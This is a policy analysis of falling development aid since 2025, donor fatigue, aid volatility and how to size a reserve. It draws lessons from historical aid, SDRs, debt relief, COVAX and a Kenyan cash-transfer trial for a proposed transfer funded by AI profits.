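The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) reports that US aid fell by 56.9% on the headline measure, the largest annual cut by any donor on record. Germany cut its aid by 17.4%, France by 10.9%, the UK by 10.8% and Japan by 5.6%. The US cut looks like a political shock. Ellmers (2026), in *While Official Development Assistance collapses, work on alternatives is too slow*, links it to the Trump administration's dismantling of USAID, the US aid agency, in early 2025.

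But 26 of the 34 donors cut their aid that year, which looks more like fatigue. The size of the cuts helps to distinguish fatigue from a shock. The OECD's percentages imply that aid from donors other than the United States fell by about 8%, and that aid from the 29 donors outside the top five fell by only about 3%. The median change among the 33 donor countries was a 6.3% cut (the 34th donor is the European Union itself).

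Some of these smaller cuts had little to do with willingness to give. Donors may count the cost of hosting refugees at home as aid, and this spending has fallen by 36.8% since it peaked in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The OECD lists lower refugee costs among the reasons for nine of the 26 cuts, and cites the timing of payments for Australia and New Zealand. Neither reason explains the other 15 cuts, including those by the United States, France and Japan.

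Fatigue also fits poorly with the years before the fall. Between 2019 and 2023 ODA rose by 32.7% after inflation, even as donors faced repeated appeals for the pandemic and Ukraine. *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that this rise hid a stagnation in core aid, which excludes Ukraine and refugee costs, that began in 2021. The OECD's figure for development projects and programmes grew by 24.2% from 2019 to 2024, but it includes aid to Ukraine while excluding refugee costs, humanitarian aid and debt relief. If SIPRI is right, core aid had stopped growing three years before the total began to fall. Fatigue could have caused that, but so could a decision to send the extra money to Ukraine.

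The 2025 fall was therefore mostly due to a shock in the United States. There was also a smaller, more widespread underlying decline, which fatigue may have helped cause.

### The projections to 2028

The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) puts net aid at $152 billion in 2026, a further fall of 6.9%. The OECD expects aid in 2028 to be 9.9% lower than in 2025. These projections use the net measure, so they are comparable with the 23.3% fall rather than the 23.1% one.

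Aid is falling because donor governments are choosing to give a smaller share of a growing income. If they had held aid at its 2025 share of GNI, the total would have risen by 1.4% in 2026 and stood 4.4% above its 2025 level by 2028. This calculation cannot show whether governments are tired of giving or would rather spend the money on something else.

The number of donors making cuts is more informative. The OECD expects 16 donors to cut aid in 2026, by $12 billion in total, and 17 to increase it, by $0.7 billion in total. If fatigue were spreading, the number of donors making cuts should rise, but it falls from 26 to 16. Part of that fall may come from the OECD's method. Only 23 of the 34 donors answered its survey. Where a donor had published no plans either, the OECD assumed that its aid would keep pace with its income, so a donor with a growing economy was counted as giving slightly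 more.

Several large donors are also partway through cuts scheduled until at least 2028. Their aid will fall year after year, as it would with donor fatigue, but because of decisions they have already made.

Actual cuts could be larger than projected. In June 2025, the OECD's *Cuts in Official Development Assistance* (2025) projected a fall of 9% to 17% for that year, and the actual fall was well beyond that range. Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters*, an independent forecast for each donor, argues that projections based on governments' stated plans are better read as a best case. The OECD has already raised its projected fall for 2026, from 5.8% in April to 6.9% in June. Donors seem to expect little recovery. According to Gavas and Casadevall Bellés (2026), in *The 2026 Development Leaders Conference*, aid leaders meeting in Madrid in late October talked about adjusting to smaller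 budgets.

### The decline after the Cold War

Aid has fallen for three years in a row only once before, after the Cold War ended. By 1996 it was 16% below its 1992 level after adjusting for inflation, according to *Western donors continue aid cuts to developing nations, says OECDC*, a news report from the G77, the developing countries' group at the UN. In 1995 aid fell as a share of national income in 16 of 21 donor countries, including the whole G7, according to SUNS's *ODA declines sharply in real terms* (1996).

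A slow decline across most donors fits the prediction for fatigue, and many people at the time called it fatigue. Boschini and Olofsgård (2001), in *Foreign Aid*, tested a different explanation, that Western governments had given aid partly to win allies against the Soviet Union and lost that reason around 1990. They followed 17 donors from 1970 to 1997 and used Eastern bloc military spending to measure how threatened the West felt. They also controlled for each donor's income, population and previous year's aid.

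Before 1990, a 10% rise in Eastern bloc military spending went with a rise of roughly 4% to 6% in Western aid. In the 1990s the link disappeared. Budget balances and new aid to Eastern Europe, two other popular explanations, had no clear effect. Eastern bloc military spending, the measure of threat, is the same for every donor in a given year, so anything else that changed for all donors around 1990 could produce a similar result. Adjusting for this problem weakened the link but did not eliminate it.

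They also tested for fatigue, using the share of World Bank projects that evaluators judged satisfactory, on the theory that donors give less when aid seems to fail. In the main model, a ten-point drop in that share was associated with about 4% less aid, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Some variants of the model showed a clearer drop of 7% or 8%. The effect was clearest for Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, five donors with a reputation for generosity whose aid showed no clear link to the Soviet threat. Disappointing results may therefore discourage donors most when they give out of concern for the poor.

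Fuchs and colleagues used the same measure and found the opposite, that donors gave less when more projects had succeeded. That link weakened once they accounted for a change after 1990. Because the two studies disagree on the direction of the effect, they give little reason to believe it is large. Both measured disappointment with results, which is only one form of donor fatigue. Neither counted how often donors received requests for money, so they don't test the claim that repeated requests make governments less willing to give.

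The 1990s suggest a third explanation, that donors lost a motive for giving, which can look just like fatigue from outside. Fewer requests or a reserve would not have restored the motive that ended with the Cold War. When a transfer loses its motive in this way, its payers need another reason to continue.

### Oil shocks, debt and banking crises

Aid levels have held up better in economic crises than in political ones. Net aid grew during most of the crises of the past fifty years, according to the OECD's historical record.

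| Period | Change in aid after inflation |
|---|---|
| Oil shocks, 1973–79 | +38% |
| Debt crises, 1982–90 | +20% |
| After the Cold War, 1992–96 | −16% |
| Covid-19, 2019–21 | +15% |
| 2025 | −23.3% |

Donors' aid grew by 4.0% on the headline measure in 2020, when their economies shrank by 4.1%, and fell in 2025, when their economies grew by 1.7%. One reason tight budgets have done so little damage to aid, Boschini and Olofsgård suggest, is that aid is such a small part of public spending that cutting it saves little.

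Banking crises may be an exception, since rescuing banks is expensive and leaves a government in debt for years. After the Nordic crisis of 1991, aid fell from peak to trough by 10% in Norway, 17% in Sweden and 62% in Finland. Dang, Knack and Rogers (2013), in *International aid and financial crises in donor countries*, studied 24 donors between 1977 and 2010. They estimated that a banking crisis left a country's aid at least 28% lower than it would otherwise have been, and that aid reached its lowest point about a decade after the crisis.

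Later data weaken that result. Mascarenhas (2025), in *The Impacts of Donor Financial Crises*, covered the same number of donors and found a similar fall in total aid in data up to 2010. With the data extended to 2018, the effect shrank to roughly a quarter of its size and was no longer statistically significant. The method may hide some of the damage because it removes any change that all donors share in a given year, and many donors had a crisis at once after 2007. All but three of the 24 had at least one crisis during the period, so there are few unaffected countries for comparison.

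The effect that remained in the longer data was a fall of up to 10.7% in aid sent through international bodies, with the low point about 17 years after a crisis began. Aid given directly to other countries did not fall. Donors also more often required recipients to buy from the donor's own firms. Mascarenhas suggests that governments under pressure protect the aid they control and benefit from. A global AI fund that paid cash to individuals would be at the other extreme, since its contributors would have little control over the money and gain no sales from it.

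Politicians often present a political choice as a budget problem. Liang and Tian (2026), in *Rising Military Spending in the Context of Falling Development Assistance*, studied Germany and the UK for SIPRI and found that cutting aid saves little compared with the planned increases in military spending. A fund that accepted the budget explanation might wait for growth to return, only to find that the money did not return with it.

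### What the polls add

If voter fatigue drives aid cuts, polls should show support for aid falling before budgets do. The OECD's *Public opinion research, global education and development co-operation reform* reviewed surveys in 2003, found that support had stayed high for almost two decades, and concluded that "there is no aid fatigue". Those decades include the 1990s, when aid fell after the Cold War, so voter fatigue does not explain that decline.

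The recent pattern is different. *What is aid for* (Oh, 2026) reports polls by the Development Engagement Lab, a research group that has surveyed people in four countries about aid since 2019. In France and Germany, the share who wanted to maintain or increase the aid budget fell from about 70% in 2020 to about 50%. The share also fell in the UK. It has since levelled off at around 50% in France, Germany and the United States, and 45% in the UK.

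A slide over several years is more consistent with fatigue than with a shock, at least in France and Germany. But none of the main reasons Oh reports people giving is about being asked too often. Nearly half of British respondents said the country could no longer afford aid. The Lab also looked at people who had stopped seeing poverty reduction as the main purpose of aid and now wanted it to benefit both sides. In France and the UK, they also doubted their country could afford it. In Germany, they had lost trust that it reached the right people, and in the United States, they no longer thought it was morally right to give.

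The levelling off may be less reassuring than it looks, because the survey question includes how much the respondent's government currently spends. After a cut, someone who answers "maintain" is agreeing to a smaller budget than before, so support can hold steady while the budget people are endorsing keeps shrinking.

People express much more support for aid when asked about it in general than when asked about budgets. In a December 2020 Eurobarometer survey cited by Mascarenhas, 91% of respondents said it was important for the EU to fund humanitarian work abroad. A campaigner for an AI transfer who relies on such general questions will overestimate how many people would defend the payment when it competes with other spending.

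Public opinion explains little of the biggest cut. The US government cut aid by more than half even though about half of Americans still wanted to maintain or increase it. If a transfer depends mostly on one country's money, who holds office there can matter more than what the average voter thinks.

### How far this applies to governments and AI firms

Governments that paid into an AI transfer would probably behave much like aid donors. Aid may have survived past recessions because it was only about 0.25% of GNI, so cutting it would have saved little. But a transfer of 1% of GNI would be four times as large, and governments might be more willing to cut it in a recession.

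Adding more donor governments would help if a shock hit one of them, but less if it hit them all. Fuchs and colleagues found that during the Cold War donors tended to give less when others gave more, which suggests some might step in when another left. The pattern was no longer clear after 1990. When the United States withdrew in 2025, the next four largest donors also cut their aid.

AI firms do not face voters, so an election would affect them mainly through changes in tax or regulation. The equivalent shocks for a firm would be a collapse in profits, a takeover or a new chief executive. A scheme would also depend on very few firms. If three firms paid equal amounts, losing one would remove a third of the income, a larger share than all aid donors together cut in 2025. A slump in the AI industry could hit all three at once, and unlike a government, a firm cannot raise taxes to get through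 it. The growth of aid during the oil shocks is therefore no reason to expect firms to keep paying in a downturn.

Fatigue could also affect firms differently. A pledge tied to profits by a formula needs no repeated appeal, which removes one cause of fatigue. But managers and shareholders could still tire of a commitment their predecessors made, and we can't tell from the aid record how likely that is.

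AI founders who give away their own fortunes are more like ordinary charity donors than finance ministries, because they can stop opening appeals when they tire of them, while a ministry employs staff to answer them. Charities can measure the effect of repeated appeals by randomly choosing which donors to ask more often and comparing what each group gives over several years. A transfer with thousands of individual donors could run the same experiment. If a transfer had only three corporate payers, there would be too few to compare, and its managers would have to judge whether fatigue caused a cut from its timing and from whether it followed a bad year, a change of management or neither.

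## Measure how unstable the payments will be and size a reserve

A cut can harm recipients, whatever its cause, even if larger payments in other years offset it. Suppose one transfer pays a family $100 a year for four years, and another pays $170, $30, $145 and $55. Both last all four years and average $100. If school fees are $60 a year, the second family cannot cover them from the transfer in years two and four, and a child who drops out in year two may not go back when payments recover. The family could save in the good years, but only if it expected the bad ones and had somewhere safe to keep the money.

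Aid volatility is how much a recipient's aid varies around its trend from year to year. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), which is zero for the first family and about 0.59 for the second. Kharas (2008), in *Measuring the Cost of Aid Volatility*, found almost the same average coefficient, 0.586, for net aid to developing countries between 1970 and 2006, compared with 0.220 for their exports and 0.111 for their total output (GDP).

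### The price of an uncertain payment

Kharas put a dollar figure on this instability by asking how much aid a finance minister would give up in exchange for a guarantee. The guaranteed sum that is worth as much as the uncertain one is its certainty equivalent. The difference between the two is the deadweight loss, which donors could avoid by paying steadily. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a straight trend line to each country's aid, and treat departures from the line as shocks.
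2. Treat the aid as the uncertain yearly return on an invisible asset the country owns, which Kharas calls "global goodwill".
3. Take the price of risk from US markets. From 1970 to 2006, American shares returned 6.4 percentage points a year more than short-term government debt. Adjusted for how much share returns varied, this gives a price of 0.388, known as the Sharpe ratio.
4. Use that price to discount the expected aid for its risk, then add back ordinary risk-free interest to get the certainty equivalent.

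With the labels for country and year left out, the loss is:

*DWL* = *E(A)* × *Sσ* / (1 + *r* + *Sσ*)

Here *E(A)* is expected aid, *S* is the price of risk, *σ* is the coefficient of variation and *r* is the risk-free interest rate after inflation.

For a country that expects $100 million, with average volatility of 0.586 and an assumed interest rate of 2%, *Sσ* is 0.388 × 0.586, or 0.227. The loss is $100 million × 0.227 / 1.247, or about $18 million, so the minister should be equally content with a guaranteed $82 million. If aid were only as volatile as exports, the loss would fall to about $8 million.

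Across all recipients, Kharas estimated the loss at 15% to 20% of aid in the years after 1995, or about $16 billion a year when the paper appeared. Over the whole period, the loss ranged from $0.077 per dollar of Swedish aid to $0.283 per dollar of American aid. The loss per dollar depends on how much a donor's aid varies and whether it rises and falls with other donors' aid, because simultaneous cuts leave a larger shortfall.

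Kharas uses the New York stock market to price the risks that a government such as Guinea-Bissau's faces, and defends this choice by comparing how often disasters strike poor and rich countries. Aid fell by more than 15% of a recipient's income per head in 72 of 4,192 two-year periods, or 1.7% of the time. Rich countries suffered income falls of that size about as often in the twentieth century, mostly because of the world wars and the Depression. Economists have used those disasters to explain why shareholders demand such high returns. Poor countries probably dislike risk even more, which would make the estimate too low.

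A more serious difficulty is that aid is only part of a country's income. Kharas's average loss from volatility is 14.8 cents per dollar when aid is measured alone, 3.8 cents when it is added to export earnings and 2.2 cents when it is added to GDP. Some volatility is useful, such as extra aid after a tsunami. The US figure drops from 28.3 cents to 5.5 cents when exports are included, which suggests that US aid often rose when recipients were in trouble.

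The right figure for an AI transfer depends on how much of a recipient's income the transfer provides. If the money is a small part of a national budget, 2 to 4 cents is a reasonable guide. A family that gets half its income from the payment has much less to fall back on, so its loss is probably closer to 15 cents.

### How much more aid varies than tax revenue

In the best-known comparison, *Volatility of Development Aid*, the IMF economists Aleš Bulíř and Javier Hamann found that aid varied much more than the revenue governments raised at home, and that the gap was not shrinking. Aid also tended to rise and fall with the recipient's economy, so it did not act as insurance.

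Hudson and Mosley (2007), in *Aid Volatility, Policy and Development*, reanalysed the same 76 countries and years (1975 to 2003). They argued that the gap between aid and revenue volatility depends on the units. Dividing revenue by GDP makes it look steady because the two usually rise and fall together, but dividing aid by GDP does not have this effect. When they measured both in constant dollars and scaled each to its own average, aid was 1.79 times as volatile as revenue in the median country. Bulíř and Hamann had put the ratio at 2.5.

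The reanalysis also contradicted an early claim by Bulíř and Hamann that the most aid-dependent countries have the greatest volatility. Relative volatility was slightly lower in those countries. But both teams found that aid was more volatile than revenue in all but a few countries, and Hudson and Mosley found that the gap was growing.

Individual payments can also swing widely while the total stays steady. Hudson (2012) points out in *Consequences of Aid Volatility for Macroeconomic Management and Aid Effectiveness* that moving money from clinics to schools leaves total aid unchanged while the clinics lose their funding. A global AI fund could likewise pay out the same sum every year while moving it between countries. Its managers should therefore measure the volatility of payments to each recipient.

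### Whether the swings themselves do harm

Countries with volatile aid often grow slowly, but the volatility may not be the cause, because an event such as a coup can both damage an economy and drive donors away. In *Is Aid Volatility Harmful?*, Aldashev and Verardi (2012) wrote that no plausible estimate of the causal effect existed. They tried to produce one by using donors' budget deficits, voting systems and election dates to identify volatility that started in the donor countries.

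The paper estimates that doubling the volatility of aid cuts a typical recipient's growth by two-thirds, from about 3% a year to 1%. A simple regression on the same data showed no harm. The data covered at most ten years for each country, and nearly all of the effect came from countries with many donors. A donor's budget trouble can also hurt a recipient through trade, so some of the estimated harm may not come from aid volatility. The two-thirds figure is too unreliable to use in designing a fund, because it depends so heavily on the method and the paper is still a preliminary draft.

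Two models give some reason to expect volatile aid to do harm. In Agénor's (2016) model in *Promises, Promises*, young people decide whether to pay for training, which the government subsidises partly with aid. An unpredictable subsidy makes the return on training unpredictable, so fewer people train. In another model, cited by Hudson, consumers' loss from volatility is 8% of the aid budget, which falls between Kharas's low and high figures.

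### Conflict after the 2025 shutdown

The closure of USAID gave researchers a much cleaner test, because the US government did not stop the money in response to conditions in the recipient countries. *Aid, Interrupted* (Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava, 2026) reports that USAID's payments to African countries fell by roughly 90% in February 2025. Three teams then compared places that had relied heavily on American aid with places that had not.

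Rohner, Sunde and colleagues (2026), in *Aiding peace or conflict?*, found that after the sudden USAID cuts, conflict rose in the African areas that had received the most support. They followed 870 regions until November 2025. In the heavily exposed ones, conflict events rose by 12.3%, battles by 7.3%, and protests and riots by 6.8%, according to Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID cuts fueled rising conflict across Africa, new study finds* (2026), a summary from one researcher's university. Conflict rose less where institutions placed stronger limits on those in power.

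Graham (2026), in *Aid shocks and political conflict*, studied 19 aid-dependent countries that already had armed conflict, and registered the analysis plan in advance. In aid-dependent areas with an average level of earlier violence, violent events rose by 40% relative to other areas. Tan and colleagues compared 44 countries at the national level and found no detectable change in conflict overall, although battles rose by 12% in the early months and militia attacks on civilians rose by 10% to 14% later. Graham's choice of countries may explain part of the larger estimate, and national averages can hide what happens in one province.

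The teams also differ on how long the damage lasts. Graham found that the effect faded after about six months, around the time most projects had restarted. But Austin Wright, one of Rohner's co-authors, warned in an NPR report that restoring the aid would not simply undo the violence, because recent conflict is the best predictor of more (Daniel, 2026). Enough money to cover half a year could prevent much of the harm if Graham is right, and would be worth even more if Wright is right, provided it arrives before the fighting starts.

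These studies measured the effects of a near-total stop that closed clinics and put local staff out of work. They provide little evidence about the effects of a 20% dip in a cash payment. In *New study*, Kraus cites an older estimate for smaller shocks, which found that aid cuts of at least 24% raised the risk of violent conflict from 2.1% to 5%.

### HIV programmes in 2025: what happened

International funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025, according to *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), the yearly report of UNAIDS. PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, supported tests for 67 million people that year, down from 84 million. But the number of people on treatment with its support fell only from 20.6 million to 20.5 million, according to the Center for Global Development's *Millions Lost Access to PEPFAR-Supported HIV Drugs*.

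The yearly figure does not show a deep fall in the middle of the year. Across 31 countries, the number of people on supported treatment fell by a combined 3.7 million after January, then recovered almost everywhere. South Africa accounted for about 2.9 million of the fall, and Lesotho reported a fall of over 50%. Some patients may have got their drugs elsewhere, and the Center for Global Development warns that the data probably contain errors and missing reports. Even so, a fund that checked its payments only once a year could miss a gap like this, which quarterly or monthly figures would show.

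Prevention fared worse than treatment. In early UNAIDS data from 62 countries, 38% fewer people received preventive drugs at least once in 2025, a drop of 1.2 million (The Straits Times, *Global aid funding cuts drive sharp drop in HIV prevention, says UNAIDS*, 2026). By November the figure was 446,000 fewer people (Euronews, *Aid cuts leave 446,000 fewer people on HIV prevention drugs, UN warns*, 2026). The two numbers are far apart, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

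### HIV and other deaths: what models forecast

Forecasts of deaths from aid cuts far exceed the deaths observed so far. *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* (Miolene, 2026) describes a study that found the cuts could kill between 9.4 million and 22.6 million people by 2030. The study projected two scenarios using data from 93 countries, where higher aid was associated with a 23% fall in death rates between 2002 and 2021 (CIDRAP, *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*). The range depends on how deep the cuts go and whether losing aid causes as many deaths as gaining it prevented.

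One early forecast for PEPFAR already looks too high. In March 2025, a simple calculation of lives saved per dollar implied about 200,000 extra deaths a year. Since then, to some degree, the US has restored money, programmes have protected their most vital services and others have stepped in, none of which the calculation allowed for. The Center for Global Development now expects far fewer deaths, though it fears that stocks and stopgaps will run out.

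### How variable AI money could be

An AI transfer would have a less stable source of money than aid. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026 and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). A payment tied directly to chip shares would have shrunk by a larger percentage in those two months than total aid did in all of 2025, the worst year for aid.

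The dot-com crash was much worse. The Nasdaq fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002 and took about 15 years to regain its peak. A fund that owns shares doesn't have to cut payments every time share prices fall, but it must then find money to cover the shortfall.

Profits can swing even more than share prices. Many leading AI companies still earn little or lose money, so a transfer funded by a share of their profits would pay almost nothing today. Once they become profitable, high fixed costs will magnify the effect of any change in sales on their profits. A firm with $100 billion in revenue and $80 billion in fixed costs makes $20 billion, so a 10% drop in revenue would halve its profit.

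A threshold magnifies the swing again, and the higher it is, the more the scheme depends on exceptional years. Suppose a formula takes a fixed share of any profit above $320 billion, the starting point in *The intelligence dividend*. If a firm's profit falls 15%, from $400 billion to $340 billion, the part above the threshold shrinks from $80 billion to $20 billion, and the transfer falls by 75%.

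Whether these swings hurt recipients also depends on when they come. If AI profits rise because machines are replacing garment workers in Dhaka, the payment grows just as wages fall, which helps offset the loss. If an AI crash sets off a world recession, recipients lose wages and the transfer together. There is no past AI windfall to study, so designers can't tell which pattern will dominate and have to use scenarios to size the reserve.

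### Working out the reserve

Suppose a fund pays out its normal yearly revenue. Revenue then halves and climbs back in equal steps over five years. To keep payments level, the fund must fill gaps of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of a year's payments, or 1.5 years' payments in total.

For other cases, the required reserve is *d*(*n* + 1)/2, where *d* is the first gap as a share of a normal year and *n* is the number of years with a gap.

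| First fall in revenue | 3 years with a gap | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| 75% | 1.50 | 2.25 | 4.13 |

Hudson cites a proposal by the economists Benn Eifert and Alan Gelb for a buffer of 50% to 100% of yearly aid-financed spending. Covering a 25% fall with a five-year recovery would take 75% of a year's spending, the middle of that range. A fund that depends on AI profits should plan for a larger shortfall.

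A second fall during the recovery does more damage than the first, because the reserve has not had time to refill. Suppose revenue drops back to half in the fourth year and the five-year recovery starts again. The fund began with 1.5 years of payments, shown here as 150%.

| Year | Revenue | Reserve left | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 30% | 100% |
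| 4 | 50% | 0 | 80% |
| 5 | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| 6 | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| 7 | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 0 | 90% |

Full payments would have needed a reserve worth 2.7 years of payments. Payments seem safe for three years and then fall by 40% within two. With perfect foresight, the managers could have paid about 84% of the full amount for seven years and 90% in the eighth. Without it, they can still trim payments a little as soon as the reserve starts to shrink, which makes the eventual drop smaller if the slump lasts.

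The reserve must also hold assets that keep their value in an AI slump. If it were invested in AI shares and their value halved along with revenue, the 1.5-year reserve would shrink to 0.75 years. The fund would pay in full in the first year, 85% in the second and 70% in the third.

Building a reserve takes years, but paying out less each year also reduces the reserve a fund needs. If revenue halves and then gradually recovers, a fund that pays out 90% of its normal revenue falls short by 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of a normal year's revenue in successive years, or one full year's revenue in total. Saving 10% a year, the fund would need ten years to build that reserve, ignoring any investment return. A fund that pays out 80% needs only 0.6 of a year's revenue and would save it in three years. An early slump is therefore the main danger for a generous young fund, unless a founding gift fills the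 reserve at the start.

Kharas's figures allow a rough test of whether a reserve is worth delaying payments to build. If a reserve worth 1.5 years of payments removed all the volatility, and each dollar of steadier payment were worth 14.8 cents more, the gain would make up for the delayed payments in about ten years. If each dollar were worth only 2.2 cents more, it would take 68 years. A large reserve is therefore much easier to justify for families who depend on the transfer than for governments with plenty of other revenue.

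### Who would want to spend it

Payers may see a full reserve as a reason to give less. Agénor describes this problem for countries that save part of their aid for a bad year. Donors can take the savings as a sign that the country cannot use the money and cut their commitments, causing the shortfall the country was saving for. An AI fund that held 1.5 years of payments would face the same risk with any government or company that could choose how much to contribute.

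Politicians also have electoral and budgetary reasons to draw on the reserve. Kharas notes that governments often increase spending before elections, and that aid can add to the increase. If recipient governments held the reserve, a minister facing a close vote could use it to raise the payment, while a payer's treasury might be tempted to use it to cover a domestic budget shortfall. Keeping the reserve in a separate account with a published formula for withdrawals would at least make either move visible.

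The fund's managers will find it hardest to protect the reserve during a boom. After several years of rising AI profits, a large reserve will look too cautious, and campaigners will fairly point out that the money could feed more people today. A published ceiling would partly address this objection. Once the reserve reached, say, 1.5 years of payments, any further surplus would go to recipients as a one-off bonus. This would avoid raising the regular payment to a level the fund could not sustain, and it would show payers that the savings had a purpose and a limit.

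## Decide between one payment and repeated payments

A payer who gives all the money at once avoids renewal decisions. No later government or board can cut the money once it arrives, and nobody needs a reserve to keep payments level. But a single payment doesn't reach people born later or share the wealth AI creates later. Repeated payments can reach children as they grow up, rise with AI profits and shift to the places where people are losing jobs, though a payer can stop them.

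The record of aid funds suggests roughly how large a single payment must be to match a promise of repeated ones. If a fund has a 97% chance of surviving each three-year round and shrinks at IDA's rate, recipients promised $100 a year for thirty years can expect about $2,010 of the $3,000. Recipients who care only about the expected total should accept any single payment above two-thirds of the promised sum, or a little less if they can invest it safely. A family that needs money every month might reasonably refuse a single payment, and an AI company whose wealth is mostly on paper might be unable to offer one.

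### The IMF's special drawing rights

In August 2021 the IMF gave its members special drawing rights (SDRs) worth about $650 billion, partly to help them cope with the pandemic. An SDR is a reserve asset that a government can exchange for dollars, euros or other major currencies. The IMF approved the allocation on 2 August, and it took effect on 23 August, according to the IMF's *Special Drawing Rights*. No country had to meet any conditions to receive or use its share.

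The IMF divides SDRs by quota, which broadly reflects the size of a member's economy, so most went to rich countries. Africa received $32.3 billion, about 5% of the total, according to Bretton Woods Project's *New IMF Resilience and Sustainability Trust (RST)* (2022). Low-income countries still gained the most relative to the size of their economies. But a country pays interest whenever it holds fewer SDRs than it was allocated. The IMF's *2021 Special Drawing Rights Allocation* (2023) estimates that low-income countries' expected interest bill had more than tripled within two years.

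In October 2021 the G20 governments promised to pass on $100 billion of their SDRs to poorer countries. Congress at first refused to approve an American share of $21 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *A Quick Rundown on Where We Stand with SDRs*. Pledges had nevertheless passed the target by June 2023, and the G20 declared success.

Two years later, about $96 billion had reached two IMF trusts that lend to poorer countries, but only about $23 billion had reached the countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Recycled SDRs* (2025). The trusts could not lend about 45% of the contributions because they needed that money to subsidise interest rates and protect contributors against losses.

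Even $23 billion overstates what the promise achieved, because the older trust had lent less since 2021 than it had available before the new contributions arrived. Only the roughly $6 billion lent by the newer trust clearly depended on the passed-on SDRs. In 2025 the older trust's new loan commitments were 36% of what IMF staff had projected, mostly because of delays in talks with individual countries, according to the IMF's *2026 Update of Resource Adequacy of the Poverty Reduction and Growth Trust* (2026).

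The original allocation needed one vote and arrived in three weeks, but passing on the rich countries' shares required contributions from 55 countries and then a separate loan negotiation with each borrower. An AI windfall paid first to rich governments, on the understanding that they would share it, could stall in the same way. A single payment avoids renewal decisions only if it goes straight to the people or countries meant to keep it.

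Recipients cannot plan on a second payment either. The IMF made general allocations of special drawing rights in 1970–72, 1979–81, 2009 and 2021, with gaps of 28 and 12 years between the last three.

### The debt relief of 2005

At their July 2005 summit, G8 leaders backed a plan to cancel debts that the poorest and most indebted countries owed to the IMF, IDA and the African Development Fund. A country qualified by completing the reforms of an earlier relief programme. The lenders then cancelled its eligible debts all at once, and its government could keep the repayments it would have made every year. Cancelling a loan therefore provides a benefit every year without requiring a new decision each time.

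The lenders still had to replace those repayments. IDA's part of the plan, which the World Bank approved in 2006, came to about $37 billion over forty years. Donors promised to compensate IDA when each lost repayment would have fallen due, which spread the bill over decades of budgets. The United States has fallen more than $2.75 billion behind on these payments, according to the Center for Global Development's *The ABCs of the IFIs*. That is about 13 times what it owes on its ordinary pledges to IDA.

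Deferring the cost moved the risk of broken promises from the first recipients to later ones. When a donor fails to pay, the countries that already received relief lose nothing, but IDA has less to give or lend to the countries that need help next. Governments may also find these payments easy to neglect, since they buy no new clinic or road and the first recipients have no reason to complain.

Nor did the relief reach everyone at once. Sudan has still not completed the earlier programme, more than twenty years after the G8 summit.

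### COVAX

COVAX bought and delivered Covid-19 vaccines, mainly for poorer countries. Gavi, the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the vaccine research coalition CEPI ran it from 2020 until 31 December 2023, according to Healio's *COVAX to end as COVID-19 vaccines move to routine immunization programs* (2023). By October 2023 it had delivered 1.97 billion doses to 146 countries and raised $1.6 billion specifically to help get them to patients, according to Gavi (2023). Researchers at Imperial College London used a model to estimate that its vaccines had averted 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries by the end of 2022, as Health Policy Watch's *COVAX Vaccines Helped Avert 2.7 Million COVID Deaths* reports.

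COVAX reached 100 economies within six weeks of starting deliveries, but export bans and other problems delayed large vaccine shipments until the third quarter of 2021, according to Down To Earth's *COVID vaccines pillar COVAX to wind down by year-end*. COVAX supplied only about 15% of all the doses given worldwide. If governments set up an AI scheme only after mass layoffs had begun, richer countries might also have dealt with their own needs first.

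Demand then collapsed. Poorer countries had said they would want nearly 550 million doses in 2023 but asked for 120 million, according to a board report by Gavi (2023). The emergency had ended, and health officials had narrowed the groups they prioritised for vaccination. COVAX closed with billions of dollars unspent. It redirected some leftover delivery money to other projects, including solar power for health centres in Ethiopia, Malawi, Pakistan and Uganda. Countries that still wanted Covid vaccines could get them through Gavi in 2024 and 2025.

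Closing COVAX was sensible because the emergency had passed, and a permanent fund might have kept buying vaccines that few people wanted. A temporary programme still needs a plan for people who will need help after it ends. Gavi could take over from COVAX, but no equivalent institution exists for families who lose their wages to automation.

### The Kenyan basic income trial

The best direct comparison of single and repeated payments comes from an ongoing basic income trial in rural Kenya, run by GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people. The trial randomly assigned 295 villages to four groups (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023, *Universal Basic Income*). About 23,000 adults received money, starting in the first half of 2018.

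| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 44 | $22.50 a month for 12 years | $3,240 |
| Short-term | 80 | $22.50 a month for 2 years | $540 |
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two parts two months apart | $500 |
| Control | 100 | Nothing | $0 |

The main follow-up survey began in October 2019 and reached 97% of households. By then, adults in the three paid groups had received roughly the same amount, but only the long-term group expected to receive much more. Any difference between the long-term and short-term groups therefore came mostly from their expectations about future payments.

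In the long-term villages, the number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and the net revenue of all businesses rose by slightly more than half. Lump sums had similar or larger effects on business, while two-year payments had noticeably smaller ones. People in all three groups worked about as much as people in the control villages, though many moved from wage work to running their own businesses.

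Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Starting a shop takes a large sum up front, which most villagers can't easily borrow or save. A lump sum provides it immediately. People with twelve years of payments have reason to save for a shop, because they will have more money to put into the business later. People with two years of payments may finish saving just as the extra income runs out, so fewer of them try.

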